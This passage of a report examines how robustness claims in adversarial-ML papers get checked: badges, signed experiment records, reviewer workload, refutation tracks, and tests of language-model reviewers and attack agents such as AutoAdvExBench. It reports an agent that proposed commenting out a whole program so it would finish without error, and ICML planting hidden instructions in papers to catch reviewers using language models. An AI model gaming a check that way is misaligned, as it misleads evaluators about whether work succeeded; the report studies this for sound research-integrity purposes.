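| Artifacts Available | The files are in a permanent public archive | Whether the code runs |
| Artifacts Evaluated: Functional | The files are documented, complete and consistent with the paper, and the code runs | Whether it gives the published figures |
| Artifacts Evaluated: Reusable | The files are functional and other researchers can readily build on them | Whether it gives the published figures |
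| Results Reproduced | Another team obtained the main results using the authors' files | Whether the evaluation has a bug or a weak attack |
| Results Replicated | Another team obtained the main results without the authors' files | Whether the attack prescribed in the paper is weak |

None of these badges requires evaluators to try an attack of their own. For the Results Reproduced badge, sysartifacts' *Available Badges* requires only that they get results consistent with the paper's main claims, within an allowed tolerance. A defense whose evaluation contains a bug could earn this badge without anyone acting dishonestly.

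Readers also need to check a badge's date. ACM swapped the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020, so an older badge may use them the other way round.

Badges also go out of date as software changes. USENIX Security evaluated 114 papers in 2022 and gave 107 of them the Available badge, 98 the Functional badge and 65 the Reproduced badge. Olszewski and colleagues followed the authors' instructions for 19 evaluated papers and reached the same verdict as the committee on 15. Most of the disagreements arose because packages had changed or the committee could open files that the public could not.

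### Signed records of experiments

A badge showing that a paper's code runs does not prove that the code produced the paper's numbers. The researchers could have made the numbers up or taken them from a luckier run. Keita and Homan argue that conferences should require "nonrepudiable" results, meaning that each reported number comes with a record of its computation that the researchers cannot later alter or deny.

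Their program, K-Veritas, creates such a record as follows.

1. The researcher adds a short prefix to the command that starts the experiment.
2. While the experiment runs, K-Veritas records its printed output and its use of the processor, memory and graphics card. It also computes a hash of every source file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file.
3. At the end, it combines everything into a single hash and sends only this hash to an independent server.
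4. The server signs the hash with a secret key that the researcher never sees.
5. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that nobody has changed the record since.

If an author later edits a figure or a log, it no longer matches the record. The record also includes the number of times the author ran the experiment under observation, which makes it harder to hide unfavorable runs. Keita and Homan admit that authors can still run experiments unobserved, feed the program false data from a modified operating system, or write a script that uses a lot of computing power and then prints chosen numbers. They argue that the system still makes fraud harder, because someone who can now cheat with just a text editor would have to run a real computation or tamper with a computer's core software.

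Researchers would have little extra work, but conferences would need an independent organization to run the servers, protect the signing keys and arrange audits. Anyone who stole a key could sign false records. A single provider could also gain too much power over which results count as legitimate, so Keita and Homan want several independent providers and would treat a signature as advice to reviewers. They expect signed records to take three to eight years to become compulsory. Their public registry held 43 records in October 2026.

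Signed records would not have prevented the best-documented failures of robustness claims, which came from weak attacks and faulty code. Keita and Homan acknowledge that a badly designed experiment can produce a valid record. But a signed copy of Sabre's source files would have let readers check whether the original experiments rounded the pixel values.

### A release package for a robustness paper

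A useful package lets other people repeat the published evaluation and then improve on it. It should contain five things.

| Item | Contents | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Code at a fixed version | A permanent copy of the complete defense and its evaluation, with one command for each table in the paper | Change the attack and run it on the published defense |
| Trained weights | The exact files behind the reported figures, with their hashes | Attack the model without retraining it |
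| Attack logs | Library versions, random seeds, step sizes, restarts and the loss at each step | Look for signs of failure, such as a search that stopped while still improving |
| Saved adversarial examples | The altered version of each image that fooled the model, and a list of which attacks succeeded on which images | Confirm each success and combine the attacks |
| A container | A packaged copy of the operating system files and libraries that the code needs | Run the code without rebuilding its environment |

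The owner of an online repository can change its contents, so a link to the repository doesn't identify a fixed version of the code. secartifacts, which organises artifact evaluation for security conferences, asks for a link to a specific version, for example by commit hash, the identifier that a repository assigns to each saved state of the code.

The list of successes for each image takes up almost no space and contains information that averages omit. In the earlier example, the model correctly labels 900 of 1,000 images, attack A breaks 400 of those, and attack B breaks 420. If the paper reports only these totals, a reader can tell only that the two attacks together broke between 420 and 820 images, which puts the combined robust accuracy between 8% and 48%. With the list, a reader can count the images that survived both attacks. A critic with a third attack can also save time by running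 it only on those images.

A container would have spared Moulton and colleagues much of the trouble with old libraries, but not the trouble with their graphics card. Containers normally use the graphics driver of the computer they run on, so an old container may fail on a new machine. Developers should therefore include a small test, for example on ten images, that runs on an ordinary processor, with the expected output. Olszewski and colleagues also recommend having a non-expert run the code from the written instructions alone before releasing it.

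For companies that will not release their code or weights, Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors give reviewers the experiment logs, the model's outputs and the short program that turns those outputs into the reported figures. This can expose arithmetic mistakes, but the authors could forge the outputs. Critics would also have no model to attack, so a robustness claim would rest on the developers' own attacks.

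## How much can peer reviewers check, and who corrects the record afterwards?

A release package helps only if somebody examines it. Before publication, only peer reviewers could do this, and they are usually unpaid researchers with their own papers to finish. At the largest conferences, each reviewer has a few weeks to judge around half a dozen submissions, and the rules do not require them to look at any code. After publication, critics can take as long as they need, but conferences have few ways to attach a correction to the paper.

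### Submissions and reviewers

NeurIPS, one of the three main machine learning conferences, received 1,678 papers in 2014 (Wei, Holt and colleagues, 2026, *The ML Community Must Build an AI-Augmented Peer-Review Ecosystem*), 9,467 in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025 (NeurIPS, 2025, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*). Submissions to ICML doubled in a single year. The conference had 12,107 valid submissions in 2025, according to a post on the discussion site CSPaper (*ICML 2025 Review Controversies Spark Academic Debate*), and 24,661 in 2026, by its own count (ICML, 2026). ICML's organisers say the pool of good reviewers has grown much more slowly.

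The table lists these numbers alongside the rules that NeurIPS (2026), ICML and ICLR give authors and reviewers. The ICLR count comes from the *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* by Paper Copilot, an unofficial tracker.

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Reviewer's load | Rule about code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 21,575 (2025) | 5,290 | About four papers, if every paper gets four reviews | Encouraged, but reviewers need not read it |
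| ICML | 24,661 (2026) | 6,552 | Five or six papers | Encouraged, and its availability counts in the decision |
| ICLR | 19,809 (2026) | 5,343 | At least six papers for anyone who is an author on three or more | Authors may attach it and mention it in an optional statement |

The NeurIPS load is an estimate based on its 20,518 reviewers. NeurIPS also had 1,663 area chairs, senior volunteers who oversee the reviews and recommend a decision, so each handled about 13 papers. ICML gave nobody a reduced load in 2026, and the reviewing period lasted four weeks, which leaves less than five days for each of six papers, alongside the reviewer's own job. Carlini describes similar pressure at the security conferences, where people get a stack of papers to review just after spending two months finishing their own submission.

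Conferences recruit the extra reviewers mainly from the people who submit papers. For most submissions, ICML expects the authors to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer, and it requires nearly everyone with four or more submissions to review. A reviewer needs the research experience of a second-year graduate student and two published papers as a primary author. ICML suggests that new reviewers find a mentor. These measures don't guarantee that a paper on adversarial robustness will have a reviewer who has ever attacked a model.

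The NeurIPS chairs acknowledge that even experienced reviewers may struggle with some topics, and they had to recruit more first-time area chairs in 2025. They also relied more on automatic matching and less on reviewers' requests for papers, because some people had used requests to collude. As a result, specialists who would have asked to review a defense paper may no longer get it.

From 2027, ICLR will limit each author to 20 submissions, or to one if they have never published at a major conference in the field. This should reduce reviewers' load somewhat, but few researchers submit more than 20 papers to one conference, so the reduction will depend largely on how many submissions come from newcomers.

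There is some evidence that the strain affects decisions. Wei and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that up to 23% of acceptance decisions could change with a different set of reviewers. They also found that most ICLR reviewers between 2019 and 2025 never replied to the authors during the discussion period. At NeurIPS, the chairs noticed that some reviewers raised their scores to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private. Persistent authors can therefore get a higher score from a reviewer who still has good reason to doubt their evaluation.

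### What reviewers have to do about code

ICML asks its reviewers whether the experiments are well designed and whether the claims follow from the results, but it does not ask them to run anything. Reviewers also rate their own confidence from 1 to 5 on the review form, and the description of level 3, "fairly confident", includes not having carefully checked the mathematics or other details.

ICML's position on code is ambiguous. It says that easy availability of code will count in the decision, but Hicsonmez and colleagues point out that it also lets reviewers ignore the supplementary files, where authors would put the code. They say that reviewers at these conferences usually browse the code for details missing from the paper. NeurIPS lets a reviewer ask for code during the discussion, and the authors can then send an anonymous link through the area chair. A few conferences go further and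 require authors to submit code, including VLDB, a database conference, and ASIACCS, a security conference. ASIACCS authors can give a reason for withholding their code, and nobody formally evaluated the code submitted there this year.

Conferences punish some bad reviewing. NeurIPS rejected 11 papers in 2025 because one of the authors had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers in 2026, about 2% of its submissions, after 398 reviewers broke its rules on using language models. According to one volunteer's account, *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, the organisers caught reviewers by hiding instructions in the submitted files that would make a language model write particular phrases, then looking for those phrases in the reviews.

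Organisers can detect such offences without understanding the paper. A reviewer who reads a defense paper carefully and writes a polite, detailed report breaks no rule by failing to ask whether the attack was strong enough.

### How long each check takes

| Check | Time per paper | What the checker needs | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for impossible results | A few minutes | The paper's figures | Evaluations that must contain a mistake |
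| Rerun the script that computes the reported figures | About 5 minutes for a short script, 45 to 60 for a long one | The model's saved outputs and the script | Errors in counting or copying results |
| Attack the defense | About two and a half hours for an expert, in one recorded case | Working code and a trained model | Weak attacks and masked gradients |

The times in the second row come from a small test by Hicsonmez and colleagues, in which five experienced reviewers checked two example scripts. The test shows little more than that the work takes minutes or an hour rather than days. The longer script contained its authors' own code for the metric, which a reviewer has to read before trusting the result.

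To check a robustness claim, the reviewer would recount the labels that the model gave to the attacked images. For Sabre, the recount would have matched the published result, because the mistake was in the attack.

Authors could make the same few minutes more useful by including the attacked images. PGD returns its starting point when the gradient is zero, so a short script comparing the attacked images with the originals would show that they had hardly changed, or had changed only at random. A full set for CIFAR-10 would fit well within the 100 megabytes that NeurIPS allows for supplementary files. The comparison would miss attacks that change the pixels a lot but in useless directions.

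The best evidence for the last row is a screen recording, Carlini (2020), *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples*. It shows every keystroke of an attack on a defense that CCS, a leading security conference, had accepted that year. The defense trains deliberate weaknesses into a model as bait, and a detector flags images that exploit them. Its developers had shared their code and a trained model. Carlini started recording before he first opened the code.

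| Minutes from the start | What Carlini had done |
|---|---|
| 26 | Set up the code and begun writing an ordinary PGD attack |
| 44 | Confirmed that this attack gave the same results as the paper |
| 72 | Adjusted the loss function and reduced the detector's score to 0.40 |
| 116 | Rewritten the attack and reduced the score to 0.25 |
| 142 | Run a tuned version for longer and reduced the score to 0.017 |

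The score is the chance that the detector rates an attacked image as more suspicious than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Carlini had therefore broken the defense after 72 minutes. He spent more than half of that time preparing and reproducing the published result. He concluded that people greatly overestimate how hard it is to break a defense, and that the work is often mechanical.

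The attack was mechanical for Carlini, who had broken more than 30 published defenses by 2024. A reviewer who had never written an attack would need much longer, and if the attack failed, nobody would know whether the defense was strong or the attack was weak. The recording also began with working code, which many papers do not have. The time it shows is therefore roughly the minimum for a full check.

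Suppose a conference receives 100 papers on defenses. Spending five minutes on each to look for impossible results would take about eight hours. Spending two and a half hours attacking each defense would take 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work for one expert. Any conference could manage the five-minute checks. A small paid team or a group of volunteer specialists could carry out the attacks, but general reviewers could not, because they each have five other papers to read.

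### Should reviewers have caught the plain errors?

Carlini's complaint against IEEE S&P concerns the easiest check in the table. The two defenses that the conference accepted in 2023 and 2024 both had impossible results in their own figures, so a reviewer needed no code to reject them. He compares them to a paper that claims to settle P versus NP, a famous problem in the theory of computation. Even a reviewer who knew no theory would find such a paper suspicious and ask for an expert. Carlini thinks reviewers should be just as suspicious of a new defense against adversarial examples, but they do not seem to be.

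Most defenses in security are eventually broken, and he would not blame a reviewer who missed a flaw that took a novel attack to expose. He says he feels bad about criticising volunteers, and he calls reviewing a thankless job. But he argues that people who agree to review must be able to do the work correctly, and that the reviewers in these two cases either lacked the knowledge or had too much to do.

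Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, make the case for the reviewers. In their experience, finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters takes much longer than the few weeks a conference allows. Reviewers get no pay, and the only reward for a good review is an occasional prize of free registration. The number of submissions has also outgrown the number of people qualified to judge them. (Schaeffer and colleagues cite a press figure of more than 27,000 submissions to NeurIPS 2025. The official count for the main track is lower, but the problem is the same with either number.)

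Each side is right about the errors it has in mind. Lack of knowledge is a better excuse than lack of time for missing an impossible result that takes five minutes to spot. A reviewer who doesn't know about the solid gray picture will see a curve that falls as the attack gets stronger, which looks normal, and will move on. Conferences could fix this by giving everyone who reviews a defense a one-page list of impossible results. By contrast, finding the faulty line in Sabre's evaluation code required reading code that most conferences do not ask reviewers to open, and understanding why a standard attack component was wrong for that particular filter.

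### Who has to prove what?

Reviewers normally have to support their objections. NeurIPS tells them that superficial reviews without evidence are worse than no review, because they add noise. This protects authors from lazy criticism, but it works badly for robustness claims. A reviewer who suspects that the attack was weak can't confirm it until somebody runs a stronger one, which the reviewer has no time to do, so the claim passes by default if unconfirmed suspicions don't count.

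Past results are a good reason to put more of the burden of proof on authors. Croce and Hein's standard attacks alone lowered robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points for about a quarter of the models they tested. Reviewers can therefore reasonably assume that a new evaluation may be too weak and ask for evidence that the attack works.

Authors could supply much of that evidence with little extra work. They could plot accuracy at increasing perturbation budgets until the attack always succeeds, and report how often the attack finds adversarial examples they planted in a modified model. A reviewer can read both results in minutes. But authors could satisfy any fixed list of requirements without thinking about their own defense, as many did when reviewers began to expect adaptive attacks.

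A specialist reader could judge whether the supplied tests were suitable. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that conferences assign an "experiment reviewer" to each paper, who would compare the authors' logs and saved outputs with the published figures. The conference would label the experiments as consistent, inconclusive, inconsistent or unavailable, and publish the label with the paper. Authors who could not supply the material would have to explain why. A "consistent" label would not mean that the method was correct or the outputs genuine, as Hicsonmez and colleagues stress, but readers might not notice the distinction.

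For a defense, the specialist should be someone who knows how to attack models, since running the authors' script wouldn't show whether a different attack would break the defense. Carlini believes that hundreds of people, if not thousands, can now break these defenses. If he is right, conferences have enough specialists to review a few hundred defense papers and mainly need to assign the papers to them. However, specialists often work on competing defenses or attacks, so area chairs would have to watch for both rivalry and favours.

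### Few retractions and little credit

A flawed paper that gets through review usually goes uncorrected. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a study that put the retraction rate for papers on AI and machine learning at 0.05%. At that rate, authors or organisers would retract two or three of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Some of the retracted papers in the study were cited more after retraction than before.

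Retraction would be the wrong remedy for most broken defenses, because a better attack does not make an honest report of the original experiment false. Readers need a notice on the paper saying that the defense's robust accuracy is now known to be lower than reported.

Conferences are badly equipped to correct the record. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest machine learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper, have no procedure for attaching a correction, and cannot force authors to withdraw. NeurIPS can revoke a paper's published status if the authors broke its code of ethics or if none of them came to present the work, but an honest mistake in the evaluation meets neither condition. Authors may make minor changes for a short time after the conference, which does not help if someone breaks the defense a year later.

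Conference organisers have little power after accepting a paper. The IEEE S&P program chairs, for example, could not get Carlini the missing code for Sabre. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) points out that organising committees serve for one year, while the publisher of the proceedings remains, and proposes making the publisher responsible for later checks.

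Critics also get little recognition. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a new training algorithm had looked good only because its developers had badly tuned the algorithm they compared it with. The researcher posted the finding on social media but never wrote it up, because other researchers would not value such a paper. A critique of one well-known paper on adversarial examples, published in the journal *Distill*, has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises. A paper on representing documents as lists of numbers has almost 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced. A reader has to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

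An informal critique, such as a blog post, is also easy to dismiss because, unlike the original paper, it has not passed peer review. Authors can therefore deny a valid objection until people lose interest. Informal critiques can also hurt authors whose work is sound, since nobody checks the accusations. In 2024 Carlini offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next defense at a top security conference before he did. He was surprised that dozens of people were not already competing to do so, but such small rewards explain why they were not.

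### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where researchers could submit critiques of published papers, including their own, for peer review. The criticised paper's authors would take part in the review, and the conference would link an accepted critique to the original paper. Reviewers would consider whether the critique is rigorous and constructive, whether it concerns a central claim, and how influential the original paper is.

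Critics can already submit to the main track, and some have won awards there. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers are often indifferent to the paper under attack, and so see little value in refuting it, and that reviewers sometimes have ties to its authors. They add that anonymous review is awkward when the evidence includes a public exchange between the two sides. They compare their proposal to the track NeurIPS created for datasets and benchmarks after deciding that its ordinary criteria did not reward that work properly.

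They deliberately avoided the word "reproducibility", because a result can reproduce perfectly and still support a false conclusion. The proposal therefore suits robustness claims, where rerunning the code often repeats the mistake. The requirement that the original paper be influential suits them less well. Many broken defenses have few readers, so a careful attack on one might not qualify, and the defense's inflated figure would remain in the literature, where later papers could cite it as a baseline.

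Researchers also have some narrower routes for correcting the record. In 2026 NeurIPS let authors label a main-track submission "Negative Results", but warned that the bar for these would be high. In its 2026 call for blog posts, ICLR invited pieces on the shortcomings of past work. The previous year, authors presented their accepted posts at the conference.

### Badges after publication

López-Moreno and colleagues propose a scheme for journals and proceedings. It would work as follows.

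1. An independent researcher picks a published paper, checks its results and submits a report with the code. The report lists the claims that the researcher checked and compares the new results with the old.
2. Reviewers, including the paper's original reviewers where possible, decide whether the evidence supports the report.
3. If the results hold up, the publisher adds a "Reproduced" or "Replicated" badge to the paper, with the same meanings as ACM's badges, and links it to the report.
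4. If the results do not hold up, the original authors can respond. The publisher links a confirmed negative report to the paper and considers a correction or retraction.

Each paper could earn only one badge of each kind, to encourage people to check a wider range of papers. Asking a coding agent to rewrite the authors' program would not count as replication, because the new version would not be independent. López-Moreno and colleagues suggest a first trial with five to ten papers over six months.

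The closest existing scheme is the "Code Reviewed" badge, which the journal *IEEE Access* has offered since 2025. Journal staff look at evidence from the authors that their code runs and produces the outputs they describe, but no outside critic takes part.

As with ACM's badges, a defense with a faulty evaluation could still earn a "Reproduced" badge. López-Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme checks whether results can be reproduced, and that reproducible work can still be wrong. They mention a benchmark for machine learning on graphs that contained wrong values for six years, an error their scheme would have missed. However, they intend negative reports to cover flaws in an experiment as well as mismatched numbers, and say that a badge could be removed in light of later evidence. It is unclear whether a stronger attack on a reproducible defense would qualify.

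### The reproducibility track at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS has adopted something related but narrower. In 2018 Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which invited people to pick an ICLR paper and try to reproduce it. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announced that the challenge, after eight earlier editions, would become an official track of the 2026 conference. It says that failed reproductions are as valuable as successful ones, and acknowledges that researchers have had little reason to do this work because the field rewards novelty.

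NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires that a study first be accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), as is or with minor revisions, between 20 June 2025 and 30 September 2026. (The announcement also applies these dates to submission, so it is unclear whether a study submitted to the journal before June 2025 qualifies.) The study must concern work that a leading machine learning conference or journal has published since 2025. A small committee then checks only whether the study suits the track. Authors present accepted studies in Sydney, but the papers remain TMLR publications and do not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings.

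These rules would have excluded a study of Sabre or AI-Guardian, because both papers appeared before 2025 and at a security conference. The track looks more promising for newer defenses. Its scope includes testing how far a published claim generalises, which could cover trying a stronger attack, though the call requires reproducibility to be the central focus. It is too early to say what difference the track has made, because authors were due to hear decisions on 7 October 2026 and the conference runs from 6 to 13 December.

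López-Moreno and colleagues argue that with any separate track, a reader of the original paper may never learn that a study of it exists. Schaeffer and colleagues avoid this by requiring a link from the original to the critique.

### Hostile critics, wrong refutations and weak incentives

Official channels for criticism could attract people with a grudge. Schaeffer and colleagues worry about petty objections and about coordinated campaigns against researchers with highly cited papers. López-Moreno and colleagues add that a checker might harass authors for data they are not free to share, and that dishonest groups might produce fake verification reports in bulk. Both proposals let the original authors respond, which should help against unfair criticism but would do less against fake positive reports, since authors have no reason to object to a badge.

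A refutation can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues cite the attack on the self-ensemble defense, whose first version exceeded its own budget, and they recommend strict review and several rounds of discussion. Ordinary peer review might not have caught that mistake, because a reviewer would have had only the usual few weeks and no duty to read the attack code. The defender found the bug because he had a strong motive to look and gained access to the private repository. Involving the original authors is therefore a practical safeguard as well as a courtesy, provided they can see the critic's code and saved images.

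Editors would have extra work too, though López-Moreno and colleagues argue that reviewing a report takes far less effort than running the experiments. They suggest appointing dedicated editors or limiting how many reports a journal handles at once.

Finding people to do the checking is harder. The 2019 edition of the reproducibility challenge attracted 173 papers, in a year when NeurIPS accepted 1,427. Under the badge scheme, a successful check earns a badge, while a negative one leads to a dispute with the authors and, at best, a link. Critics also risk losing goodwill among their colleagues. Carlini wrote that several people he respects tried to talk him out of publishing his post about Sabre, and that he did not expect it to make him any friends. The risk is greater for a graduate student who will soon need a job from the people being criticised.

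Students have done some of this work because it earns them course credit. The University of Amsterdam built a course around the reproducibility challenge, and NeurIPS praised the quality of the results in its announcement. Students can rerun a defense's code and compare the results with the reported figures as well as anyone, and a successful attack is valid no matter who made it. But if a student's attack fails, inexperience is a likely explanation, so the failure adds little support for the claim of robustness.

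## Can language models do the checking?

Few specialists can check a robustness claim, but language models are cheap enough to use on every submission. A model could look for impossible results in a paper, get the published code to run, or attack the defense. Attacking the defense is the hardest of these tasks, but a successful attack on an image classifier is the easiest result to verify.

### GPT-4 and the 2019 checklist

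In 2024 Carlini tested GPT-4 on the Sabre paper. He gave it the 2019 checklist and a screenshot from the paper, told it which paragraph or figure to focus on, and asked for one sign that the evaluation might be flawed. GPT-4 identified both impossible results. It estimated from the paper that Sabre kept 92.66% accuracy under max-norm changes of 0.5, and it cited the argument about the solid gray picture. It also pointed out that accuracy on a set of spoken commands rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD.

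GPT-4 was vaguer about the cause of the second result. It suggested that the model might have overfitted to adversarial examples, or that the method or the numbers might be wrong. The real cause was in the code, which GPT-4 did not have.

Diallo and Patras objected that nobody should use generative models to judge research papers, because they often produce false information and their inputs bias their answers. The point about bias applies to this test, because the question assumed that something was wrong, and Carlini, who already knew about the flaws, chose the figures and confirmed the answers himself. The test therefore can't show how often GPT-4 would have found the flaws unaided in a 19-page paper, or how many faults it would have reported in a sound one.

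The objection doesn't make the two results credible, because anyone can check them without a language model. Diallo and Patras accepted that the gray-picture argument is sound in theory, but replied that an attack might fail to find such a change. An attacker can make the change without searching, by setting every pixel to gray. If the attacks in the paper missed this change, they were too weak to support the reported accuracy.

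### Planted errors and false alarms

Later studies have measured how many errors models find. Nobody has a complete list of the real mistakes in a published paper, so researchers usually plant errors and count how many a model catches. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI papers, had to combine two methods. To measure false alarms, people judged 316 possible mistakes that a model had flagged in 60 papers. To estimate what the model missed, the researchers planted 90 errors in 15 other papers.

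In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the broadest recent test, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were in the mathematics, numbers, citations or general consistency of the papers, and ranged from subtle to blatant. A blatant numerical error might be a set of percentages that add up to more than 100%, similar to the impossible figures in Sabre.

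On the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81% of the errors. Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built from several models and checking programs, found 77%. Two small models trained specifically on paper reviews found less than 3%.

The choice of model mattered most, but instructions helped some models a great deal. The table shows the share of errors that each of three models found in the astrophysics papers, first with a one-sentence request for a referee report and then with 978 lines of instructions.

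| Model | One sentence | 978 lines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

Zubeldia and colleagues also gave every system an unaltered copy of each paper. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10%, and most of the false alarms were about mathematics. These rates are less certain than they look, because language models decided whether many of the alarms were false. A component of Skepthical, one of the systems under test, judged the mathematical alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues compared their automated scoring with a human's on only one paper.

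In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of them at a cost of about 30 cents per paper, and all the systems together caught 93. But GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper, of which roughly seven matched a planted error. Litvak did not measure how many of the other comments were valid, but some probably were, since the original papers had faults of their own.

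All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and every exclusion. This weakness matters for robustness claims, where the worst fault is often something missing, such as a threat model, an adaptive attack or a preprocessing step. A checklist may help because it names each item to look for. Neither study tested this, or whether a model can judge if an attack suits a particular defense.

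Models with error rates like these could still save reviewers time on the easiest check. Suppose that 10 of 100 defense papers contain an impossible result, and that a model flags 8 of those 10 and wrongly flags 9 of the other 90. At five minutes per paper, a person could check the 17 flagged papers in less than an hour and a half, while checking all 100 would take more than eight hours. The person would miss two papers with impossible results, which reviewers might have caught by checking all 100.

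### Artifact evaluation by language model

To rerun published code, a model has to act as an agent, issuing commands, reading the output and deciding what to try next. In March 2026, Heye and colleagues tested a three-part system of this kind on code from security papers. They compared its results with those of Olszewski and colleagues, who had tried to run the same code by hand.

1. A small language model reads the paper and the installation notes and rates how reproducible the work seems.
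2. An agent tries to install and run the code inside a container, correcting errors as they appear.
3. The small model looks in the paper for common flaws of method, such as testing only under laboratory conditions.

Heye and colleagues report that for 72% of 126 papers, the first two parts together correctly determined whether the code would run. The counts in the table are calculated from their percentages.

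| Verdict of the system | Code ran for the human team | Code did not run for the human team |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 9 | 11 |
| Does not run | 24 | 82 |

The system's 72% accuracy is lower than the 74% a program would have scored by always answering "does not run". That answer was correct for 93 of the 126 papers. The system also rejected 24 of the 33 programs that people had managed to run, so a conference could not safely use it to discard submissions.

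The initial rating was little use as a filter, because it let through 124 of 130 papers, and three of the six it rejected had code that ran. The agent was more useful. In a larger test on 311 papers, it set up a working environment for 23 of the 82 programs that the human team had been able to run, which would have saved evaluators that work.

The agent also reported success on 46 programs that had not run for the human team. It may have repaired some of them, since the team had spent at most an hour on each, but others may be false successes. During development, the agent once proposed commenting out an entire program so that it would finish without an error. Heye and colleagues changed the agent's instructions to prevent this, but an evaluator still has to check the program's output.

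The search for methodological flaws went better. For seven common flaws, the small model was right 90% to 100% of the time. However, Heye and colleagues had only 30 labeled papers and used ten to set up the method, so these figures are based on about 20 papers.

Some failures were caused by the test computer, which had no graphical desktop and lacked the special hardware that some programs need. A better agent would probably have avoided others. This one gave up on an experiment because it could not operate an interactive text editor, although a single command could have made the same change. Heye and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the agent and a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 for the reading. Both were far behind the best models of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

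### A trial at a real conference

The Bioinformatics Open Source Conference (BOSC) used a more capable agent in 2026. *AI-assisted pre-review of open-source software submissions* (Ohta, Harris and Carbon, 2026) describes how Claude Code gathered facts about 60 submissions before the human reviewers began. For example, Claude Code checked whether the code was available and whether its license matched the one on the submission form. A second program, Runabilly, used an agent to build and test the software in a disposable container, with a one-hour limit. The reviewers made all the decisions.

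Runabilly attempted 44 submissions. It built 17 successfully and gave 18 a warning, meaning the code looked sound but needed something the container could not supply, such as a graphics card, a paid license or a large dataset. Four submissions contained no software to build. Of the five failures, one came from a fault in the source code. The others came from dead links or code that its developers had not packaged as a buildable project.

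Robustness evaluations usually need a graphics card, a dataset and a trained model, so many would probably get a warning unless the conference supplied these. A successful build also doesn't show that the published results can be reproduced, because Runabilly required the software to pass its own tests, if it had any, but did not compare its output with those results.

Seventeen of the 28 reviewers answered a survey afterwards, and 15 of them had used the results. All 15 found the results at least somewhat helpful, and 10 said they saved at least three minutes per review. Nine always double-checked the results and the other six sometimes did, but only two noticed an error, and both errors were minor. Reviewers who disliked the experiment may have been less likely to answer.

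Ohta and colleagues trace most of the agent mistakes they saw to gaps in their own scoring rules. For example, when authors declared a valid license but left the license file out of the repository, the agent gave a failing score where the organisers had intended a medium one. They expect agents to do well only where the criteria are precise. By that standard, an agent is well suited to checking whether the largest change exceeds 8/255 but poorly suited to judging whether an attack is strong enough.

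### AutoAdvExBench

An agent can check a robustness claim by trying to build a stronger attack instead of answering a vague question about it. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote the code that broke the AI-Guardian defense, but Nicholas Carlini told it what to write. AutoAdvExBench measures whether agents can break defenses without such guidance.

Carlini and colleagues included 51 implementations of published defenses from the 46 papers whose code they could run. They added 24 exercises from a self-study course, which implement defenses from the literature in short, readable code. For each defense, the agent can receive the paper, the source code, a working function that runs the model, the perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It has to alter the images without exceeding the budget.

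A defense counts as broken if the attack reduces its accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unaltered images. If the agent returns the images unchanged, the average accuracy is 85.8%. Giving the agent the paper did not help and sometimes made the attack worse, because agents usually got stuck on the code before they needed to understand the idea behind the defense.

When Carlini and colleagues asked three language models to write an attack, the models broke none of the defenses, even with eight attempts at each. When the models could run their code and correct it up to 30 times, they broke three. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works in four steps, as a human attacker would.

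1. Write a function that takes an image and returns the defended model's probability for each class.
2. Make that function differentiable, so that it has a gradient. A rounding step, for example, needs a replacement such as BPDA.
3. Change the images with a single step of the fast gradient sign method, to see whether the gradient points in a useful direction.
4. Extend the single step to PGD and return the altered images.

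The table shows how far the agent got on the 51 real defenses when it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the March 2025 version of the study.

| Step | Defenses that passed | Defenses lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model | 31 | 20 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 | 9 |
| Single-step attack | 13 | 9 |
| PGD | 11 | 2 |

Half of the 40 failures came before the agent had the model running in the required form, and another nine came before it had a gradient to work with. Some defenses alter the image with complicated code that is hard to rewrite. Others give random outputs, which led the agent to reject a correct function because its results did not match exactly. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version lacks.

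Gradient masking caused many of the later failures. In one case, a component had no usable gradient, so the agent substituted the sum of the pixel values, which gave the attack no useful direction. In others, the agent could take steps along the gradient but did not work out why the attack made no progress. Human attackers solved these problems in 2018, and their published solutions were probably in the models' training data.

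### Scores in mid-2025

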